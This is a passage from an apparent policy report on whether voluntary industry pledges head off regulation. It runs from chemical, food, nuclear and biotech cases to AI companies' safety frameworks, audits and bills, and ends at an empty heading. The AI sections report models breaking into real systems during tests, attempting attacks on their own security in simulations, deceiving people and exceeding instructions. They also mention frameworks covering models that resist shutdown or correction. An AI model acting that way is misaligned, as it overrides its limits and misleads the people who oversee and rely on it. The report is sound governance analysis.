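The EPA began 33/50, its first large voluntary programme, in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% from 1988 levels by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies could set their own goals and faced no penalty for missing them. In *33/50 Program: The Final Record*, EPA (1999) counted 1,294 members out of 10,167 eligible companies. By 1995, members had cut their releases by 64% and non-members by 40%.

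That comparison flatters the programme, because the count starts three years before it did. The EPA's totals can be split into the period before the programme and the period when it ran:

| | Average fall per year, 1988–1990 | Average fall per year, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-members | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The companies that later joined were already cutting much faster than the rest. Once the programme was running, the rate of reduction rose by 3.8 points among members and 4.9 points among non-members, so on this crude measure joining produced no additional reduction. However, the baseline covers only two years, and some non-members may also have responded to the EPA's invitation without signing up. A binding treaty on the ozone layer was also forcing everyone to phase out two of the 17 chemicals.

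More careful studies disagree. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and corrected for self-selection. They found that joining cut a member's releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon estimated the reduction at less than 19%, and Vidovic and Khanna found that it disappeared when they controlled for changes affecting all firms in a given year. The choice of sample also matters, because non-members in Innes and Sam's sample had made larger cuts than members before the programme, whereas the EPA's totals show the opposite.

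Innes and Sam mainly studied what members got in return. The EPA had called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from inspectors. By 1995, however, members' plants had 26% to 37% fewer inspections than they would have had otherwise, depending on the statistical model, and were 44% less likely to face enforcement action. The inspection model controlled for how much each plant released, so lower releases alone can't explain the drop. A recent enforcement action also made a firm 12 percentage points more likely to join. Firms in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were also more likely to join, as Maxwell and colleagues' model of self-regulation would predict.

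The law stayed the same and only its enforcement weakened, so a count of bills and votes would miss this form of forestalling. The public may still have benefited if members really cut their releases by 45%, because inspectors could spend their time on worse plants. But if Vidovic and Khanna are right, the public gave up inspections and got nothing in return.

The exchange of regulatory relief for self-regulation looks worse in the case of Responsible Care. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) reports that members received fewer planned workplace-safety inspections, which are not triggered by a recent accident or complaint. Members' overall chance of an inspection was no lower, but regulators were giving some credit for membership in a scheme whose members were not polluting less.

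### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government invited food and alcohol companies, among others, to sign public health pledges under the Responsibility Deal. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By May 2017 the deal had 776 partners.

Evaluators of the Public Health Responsibility Deal could not compare members with non-members because they had no suitable control group and no measurements from before the launch. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, instead assessed additionality by judging which of the partners' reported actions the scheme had likely prompted. The share was 11% for alcohol, 26% for food, 15% for physical activity and 7% for health at work. Such judgements are rough, but the partners agreed with them. One said in an interview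 that "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering".

Industry had a large part in writing the pledges. Sixteen of the 21 people on the main steering group represented major industries, as did 11 of the 15 on the alcohol group. Most pledges offered consumers information, and few addressed price, marketing or the contents of products, where the evidence of an effect was stronger. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, joined the early talks on alcohol but refused to sign. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected that the measures were weak and that the consequences of breaking a pledge were unclear.

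Salt offers a better test, because England had tried a different voluntary scheme just before. From 2003 to 2010 the Food Standards Agency, a public body, set salt reduction targets for 85 categories of food and monitored progress, while ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies fell short. Under the Responsibility Deal, partners took over setting later targets and reported on their own progress. Men's average daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year under the agency's scheme and by 0.11 grams a year after 2011. For women, the yearly fall shrank from 0.12 grams to 0.07.

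Both schemes were voluntary, so the slowdown suggests that independent targets and a believable threat helped. But only two of the main national surveys came after the change, and companies may already have made the easiest cuts. One expert told the Science Media Centre that salt reduction had stalled because many people dislike unsalted food.

Knai and colleagues found that partners joined the scheme mainly to help their reputation and meet corporate responsibility goals, and to a lesser extent to avoid regulation. In 2013 ministers dropped a plan for a minimum price for alcohol in England, but drinks companies had also lobbied against it directly. The scheme did not stop the government from announcing a sugar levy on soft drinks in 2016.

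### Germany's climate declaration of 1995

The clearest case of an industry offering a pledge in place of a law was in Germany. In the early 1990s the government was considering an energy tax and an ordinance requiring factories to use their waste heat. In March 1995 the main industry associations declared that they would cut their carbon dioxide emissions or energy use by up to 20% by 2005. They asked the government to give this pledge priority over new rules and taxes, and the government shelved both plans.

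The 20% cut applied to emissions per unit of output, so total emissions could stay the same if production grew by 25% (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). In 1996, after criticism, the associations dropped the words "up to", moved the baseline from 1987 to 1990 and let an outside research institute monitor them. By the end of the decade they were well on the way to the target. Much of the improvement came from eastern Germany, where old factories closed or modernised after reunification, as they would have done without the declaration.

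A new German government introduced an energy tax in April 1999, and manufacturers at first paid a fifth of the normal rate. The declaration may have helped delay the tax by about four years, and perhaps contributed to the discount. But manufacturers would have argued for a discount anyway, since many of their foreign competitors didn't pay an energy tax.

### Nuclear peer review after Three Mile Island

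In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant roughly every two years, spend days watching people work, and rate the plant. The institute keeps its reports confidential but shares the ratings with the chief executives, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face peers who know the rating.

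Poor ratings also cost companies money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. The insurer requires companies to belong to the institute. Under a 1975 law, every reactor owner must help pay for an accident at anyone else's plant. The institute also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a reactor. King and Lenox report that the institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

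In a 1994 study cited by King and Lenox, Joseph Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns, a common indicator of how well a plant is run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. No one can say how much of this the institute caused, because all the companies joined at once, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its own rules. Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, after years of visits by both the institute and the commission, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining.

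The institute did displace law on one subject, the training of plant staff. In 1982 Congress told the commission to issue rules or guidance on training. The commission responded in 1985 with a policy statement that left training to the institute's accreditation programme. A federal appeals court decided in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, and in 1993 the commission issued one that largely wrote the industry's approach into law. The voluntary programme seems to have been more a basis for regulation than an obstacle to it, though it took a lawsuit to get a binding rule.

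### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, discussed the risks at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and required stricter laboratory precautions for riskier ones.

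The moratorium was voluntary, but the guidelines were only partly so, because scientists could lose their NIH grants for breaching them. In 1981 the NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline, who had tried gene therapy on patients abroad without the necessary approval. Private companies faced no such penalty, so compliance was voluntary for them.

Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977, and the leading ones would have bound companies as well, but none passed. The guidelines gave legislators a reason to wait, but scientists were also lobbying hard against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the weakened bacteria they used could not easily survive in people or turn into a dangerous strain. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the most far-reaching bill, stopped pressing for it.

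The outcome suggests that heading off a law did little harm. Nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism from these laboratories, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 as the feared hazards did not appear. A strict law might have kept precautions in place after researchers no longer needed them and slowed useful products such as human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982.

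Legislators could not have been sure of this in 1977. They were relying on scientists who wanted to continue their work and on an agency that both funded and policed the research. If the danger had been real, the gap in coverage of private companies would have become more serious as those companies took over more of the work. The guidelines were a reasonable substitute for a law while most of the people who could cause an accident depended on the NIH for money. The case is less reassuring about an industry where nobody has that leverage over the leading developers.

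### When self-regulation works

In the Tuck School's article, King says self-regulation needs an outside power that can discipline members, either a government threatening regulation or a campaign group. It also needs impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules as circumstances change. Nuclear power had all of these, and the Food Standards Agency's salt programme had at least the first two. Responsible Care added checks but lacked outside discipline, and the checks did not reduce its members' emissions.

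Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why it is hard for self-regulation to work without sanctions. Bad performers have a reason to join so that they can hide among the good ones, members have a reason to stop trying once they are in, and every company would like to share the industry's good name while others do the work of earning it. Trade associations can't easily solve this themselves, because antitrust law often limits how far they may punish members and their boards consist of the companies they would have to punish.

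The nuclear companies had other advantages that few industries share. There were not many of them, and because regulation limited competition between them, a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that didn't. They also remained under government regulation throughout, so the institute's record supports using peer review alongside binding law but provides little evidence about whether peer review could replace it.

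### Eight warning signs

Some features recur among voluntary schemes that displaced law, or relaxed its enforcement, but did little to reduce the harm. No single feature proves that a scheme is of this kind, and some of the better schemes had one or two of them.

1. The pledge comes just after a credible threat of law. German industry made its climate declaration while the government was considering an energy tax. The nuclear institute also began under threat, so the timing matters most where nothing will keep the scheme strict after the threat has passed.

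2. Membership is broad and the terms are shallow. The Responsibility Deal had hundreds of partners, most of whose reported actions were probably under way already. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that such breadth can lower public demand for a law even without depth.

3. There is no measurable target. Responsible Care's pollution code asked for reductions of no particular size. The 33/50 programme, for all its faults, had numbers, so the EPA could report that 186 of the 779 companies with measurable pledges had missed them.

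4. No outsider checks compliance, or nothing happens to a company that fails. For more than a decade Responsible Care's members marked their own work. Certification then supplied a check, but without a penalty tied to emissions it had no measurable effect on them.

5. Companies use the pledge in lobbying against a bill. In July 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on protecting chemical plants from terrorists. The industry's trade association lobbied against it and pointed to a new security code under Responsible Care. The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate, and Congress did not authorise federal security rules for these plants until 2006.

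6. The scheme gives duties to users who cannot control the risk. One of the Responsibility Deal's options was to print the salt content of dishes on menus. A diner can use that to choose another dish, but can't take the salt out of bread or sauce that a manufacturer has already made.

7. Companies privately know that the remedy fails. The plastics industry promoted recycling despite private doubts. This is the hardest sign to find in time, because the evidence is in internal papers.

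8. Companies loosen their promises once keeping them becomes costly. Coca-Cola had promised to use 50% recycled material in its packaging by 2030. In December 2024 it replaced this with 35% to 40% by 2035 and dropped a separate goal for reusable packaging. Loosening can be justified, as it was for recombinant DNA, where the NIH relaxed its guidelines after experiments had shown less danger than scientists feared. Coca-Cola had no comparable evidence that plastic waste had become less harmful.

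## Audits of whether AI companies keep their commitments

AI companies don't file anything like the toxic-release reports that let researchers check Responsible Care, so auditors of AI commitments mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### Scoring the 2023 White House pledge

The most detailed audit of the 2023 pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. The researchers turned the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They used these to score the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

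In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children and "proactively manage the risks of AI". The first four promises each became an indicator, but the fifth, which would have been very hard to check, did not. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company needed published evidence that the team existed and had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it.

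Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator (480 scores each), using documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores (guessing would have produced about 50%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The initial disagreements covered about seven indicators per company, worth 24 points out of 100, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

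The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. They earned eight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Google and Amazon earned one each. The other eleven companies earned none, though some of them barely develop models. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. That figure is misleading because it includes full scores for the eight companies that don't make models that produce such content.

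These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. A company that published a good policy and then ignored it would get full marks. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish anything, and some had good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. The researchers also marked generously because the pledge was vague. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

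The audit can't measure how much the pledge changed companies' behavior either, because it has no scores from before the pledge. Some results suggest that companies mostly kept the promises that suited them. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also promotes their products. The researchers suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments were closer to how they already did business. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The government created that institute after the pledge, so its creation may explain the agreements better than the pledge does.

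Wang and colleagues suggest that companies that sign future commitments publish a report after six months, partly to show what they changed because of the commitment.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. Three companies already had detailed policies before Seoul, so the commitment can explain at most nine of the twelve published frameworks. If it prompted even a few of those nine, that is a clearer effect than anyone has shown for the White House pledge.

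A framework can still commit a company to very little. The research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, so most companies could triple or nearly triple their scores by copying their competitors.

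SaferAI graded what companies had promised, not whether they had kept their promises. It found that the promises were often worded too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel considers published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so it can give credit for work that a company has not publicised. No company got better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The grades cover safety practices in general, so a company could keep all its commitments and still get a poor grade.

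### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. The company described the release as experimental and said a report would follow when the model became generally available. A short model card appeared about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained too little about testing for dangerous capabilities.

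In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. They disagreed partly about whether an experimental release counts as a release. The parliamentarians had the stronger case on this point, because millions of people could use the model, but nobody had the authority to rule on it, and Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

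Google published a report under its safety framework when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. The criticism may have prompted this, but by then Google had signed the EU's Code of Practice and California had passed SB 53, so it also had legal reasons to publish on time.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Auditors who check conduct only against the current text will miss the change, so they also need the older versions.

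| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: pausing** | 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | 2026: delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| **Anthropic: thresholds** | 2023: fixed safety levels, each with required safeguards | 2026: each threshold calls for a strong argument that the model is safe, with no fixed list of controls |
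| **Anthropic: rivals** | 2024: safeguards required whatever rivals do, with an exception if a rival crosses a threshold unprotected | 2026: the strictest measures are recommendations to the whole industry |
| **OpenAI: pausing** | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains critical after safeguards | 2025: halt development at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
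| **OpenAI: thresholds** | 2023: four risk levels, with persuasion among the risks | 2025: two levels (High and Critical), with persuasion handled elsewhere |
| **OpenAI: rivals** | 2023: no provision | 2025: OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between then and July 2026.

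Several of the early revisions relaxed the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its next security standard, ASL-3, to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it. That may be correct, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to assume that a change made so soon before the release was unrelated to it. The policy still constrained Anthropic, since ASL-3 required it to run filters against requests for help with biological weapons.

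The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

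Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do research on the best models. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. It acknowledges in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome, which is slightly different from loosening a promise that has already become so.

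Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards before going ahead. Neither promise applies if Anthropic and two rivals are a few months apart and one of the rivals is careless, which is the kind of race in which a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but no auditor could find that it had broken that promise.

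A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test requires progress to accelerate overall. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, the model would not qualify, even though the tools had doubled the pace. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration. This interpretation also delays when its promises about pausing begin to apply.

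Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve. These changes help outsiders see what Anthropic is doing, but the annual review covers only procedure, so reviewers could find that Anthropic had complied even if they thought its decision was reckless.

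The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic says in the policy itself that it always intended the document to change. That is a fair defence against the charge that it broke its own rules, but it doesn't settle whether the new policy is consistent with the promise it made at Seoul. Signatories there committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and made no exception for cases where their rivals were careless. The signatories chose their own thresholds, however, so Anthropic could argue that it still complies.

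OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced a version from December 2023. OpenAI said it revised the framework because more capable models needed better planned safeguards and faster releases needed tests it could run at scale. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit its new definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

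Under the new clause on rivals, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Having to announce the change will make OpenAI more hesitant to lower its safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

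*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the change, praises the new version's clearer structure and its attention to models that might cause harm inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, though the company could add other precautions instead. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do society little good if only one company has them. The third version, from September 2025, extended the framework to models that could manipulate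 people on a large scale and models that might resist human attempts to correct them or shut them down.

All three companies have therefore made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. Free-riding is a reasonable worry, but it is also an argument for a law. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, where it calls outside governance of all the leading developers the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

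### OpenAI slows down, then cancels a model

The best evidence that a safety framework can restrain a company comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

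On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The slowdown was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August and had concluded by 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, it released the model to a limited group of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first announcement.

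Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the framework. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls, which it can argue were the safeguards it had to specify. On a stricter reading, all work should have stopped until OpenAI had written the standard down. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it still described the update as future work.

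OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, and nobody outside the company had to agree. An internal group advises on such decisions, but leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities.

OpenAI's own tests found large improvements in Astra over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations designed to tempt a model into attacking the security systems around it, with the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that Astra was safer to release than its predecessor would have been with the same abilities. They can't show how much of the improvement came from the weeks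 of delay, since OpenAI also credits alignment research that had been running for much longer.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

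Cancelling a finished model is expensive, and a company that cared only about publicity could more easily have released it with more warnings. But cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it might have, because its customers already had something new. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched three other GPT-6 models that same month.

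### Commitment, law or reputation?

The written commitment explains the August decision on Astra better than the others. OpenAI acted on Astra because of a test result, before the model had caused any known harm, and named the threshold in its framework that the result might have crossed. The two-week training pause is weaker evidence because it followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and a company whose model has just hacked another company would probably stop to secure its network even without a framework. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it also listed the break-in first among its reasons for acting.

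The framework does less to explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. It sets capability thresholds in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, but no numerical limit on how often a model may deceive people. It lists low levels of deception only as one of several possible arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 with heavy monitoring and claimed to be following the framework. The cancellation fits better with OpenAI's newer promise, made in August, to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

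OpenAI might also have cancelled GPT-6.1 for commercial reasons, even if it had made no promises, because customers who let a model work unsupervised on their files don't want it to lie or exceed its instructions. The cancellation would still be good for those customers, but we would learn little from it about what happens when a dangerous model is also a good product.

The law probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. In May 2026 OpenAI put its practices under the Californian and European rules on safety frameworks into a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It kept the older framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires, so it is less clear that a breach of the older framework alone would be illegal. California's fines are also small for a company of OpenAI's size. Lawsuits would be a bigger worry if a model known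 to be deceptive later caused serious damage.

The threat of new laws put more pressure on OpenAI than existing laws did. While OpenAI was pausing work on Astra, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The cancellation of GPT-6.1 became public the day before OpenAI signed the White House accord. The timing may be a coincidence, since companies don't control when test results arrive, but it would have suited a company that wanted to show it could police itself very well.

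Reputation is the hardest explanation to separate from the rest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Investors might value a company that avoids disasters, or they might worry about one that keeps delaying its products. OpenAI also had bad publicity to repair. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* had reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

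Comparing the two companies provides weak evidence that written commitments matter. Both had found that their models had broken into real systems during tests, and both had shareholders to consider. OpenAI, whose framework still contained an instruction to halt, slowed down, while Anthropic, which six months earlier had removed its unconditional promise to pause, insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue. But Anthropic may have been right about its safety measures, or it may not have had a model as dangerous as Astra, and a comparison of two companies can't rule out either explanation.

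Better evidence probably exists in OpenAI's internal records, which outsiders have no right to see. The company's framework requires it to document its internal safety group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Those records could show whether the people who stopped GPT-6.1 were discussing the framework, the law, the share sale or a model that didn't work properly.

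## What happened to AI bills while voluntary commitments were on offer

Between 2023 and 2026, legislators in Brussels, California, New York and Washington debated binding rules for AI developers while the companies' voluntary commitments were in place or under discussion. Some bills failed, some passed in a weaker form, and some made the companies' own practices compulsory. Decision-makers gave their reasons in letters, veto messages and floor speeches, which can help show whether a pledge changed the outcome.

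### How a legislative record can show forestalling

A pledge can have prevented or delayed a law only if the people who decided against the law knew about the pledge or expected it. If it influenced them, some probably mentioned it as a reason to wait. Other explanations for their decision must also be weaker. If a president had already promised to veto every AI bill, a senator's praise for a pledge would explain little about why a bill failed.

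The best evidence that voluntary commitments head off regulation would be a case in which a legislator supported a bill, then withdrew that support because of a pledge. No such case appears to be on record for AI. The reasons politicians give are weaker evidence, because politicians choose reasons that sound good. A governor worried about losing tax revenue might praise the industry's sense of responsibility instead, and a senator reassured by a pledge might talk about competition with China.

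### Codes of conduct in place of EU rules, 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The EU's member governments also had to agree to the AI Act's final text. On 10 November, representatives of France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding duties for these models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of the meeting.

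About a week later the three governments circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish model cards describing their models' capabilities and limitations. Breaking a code would carry no penalty at first, though the EU could add sanctions later if companies kept violating the codes.

The G7 countries had already published a voluntary code for AI developers on 30 October. In their joint paper, the governments that wanted to avoid binding rules suggested that the European codes follow the G7 code's principles.

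The three governments also had reasons to object that did not depend on the G7 code. They argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, not in the model itself, and that untested rules would hold back European developers. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both of which lobbied against the duties, and one of Mistral's advisers was a former French digital minister. The code gave the governments a counter-proposal, which they needed because the Parliament would not accept having no rules.

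The law covers foundation models despite the proposal. Under the deal negotiators reached on 9 December, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

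France, Germany and Italy may have narrowed the rules somewhat. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and probably only one or two models had passed that threshold at the time. But Spain, which was chairing the governments' side of the talks, had proposed stricter rules for the most powerful models before the three countries objected.

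### California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that violated these requirements. Both chambers passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

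By then the largest developers had signed both the White House pledge and the Seoul commitments, but Newsom mentioned neither in his veto message. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences, which suggests that voluntary promises had not satisfied him. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month.

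Newsom referred to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing, which was the closest he came to citing a voluntary scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute at the end of August, as the legislature was finishing its work on SB 1047. Those agreements may have made federal oversight look more substantial, but Newsom did not mention them. He also said that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act.

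Supporters of SB 1047 used the pledges in their arguments more than its opponents did. OpenAI argued in a letter that August that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would require large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, which they had already committed to doing. After the veto, he said voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

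The bill included audits, a shutdown requirement and legal liability that OpenAI had never promised to accept, so the company's opposition doesn't prove that it wanted to escape its own promises. Anthropic, which had made similar promises, asked for amendments and got several of them. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that had promised to run safety tests could therefore accept a law requiring them, but only after legislators had softened it.

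Newsom's economic worries explain the veto much better than the pledges do. Earlier in September he had said publicly that the bill could have a chilling effect on the industry, particularly on developers who release their models openly. Google, Meta, prominent investors and several members of Congress from his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill.

### The White House accord of September 2026

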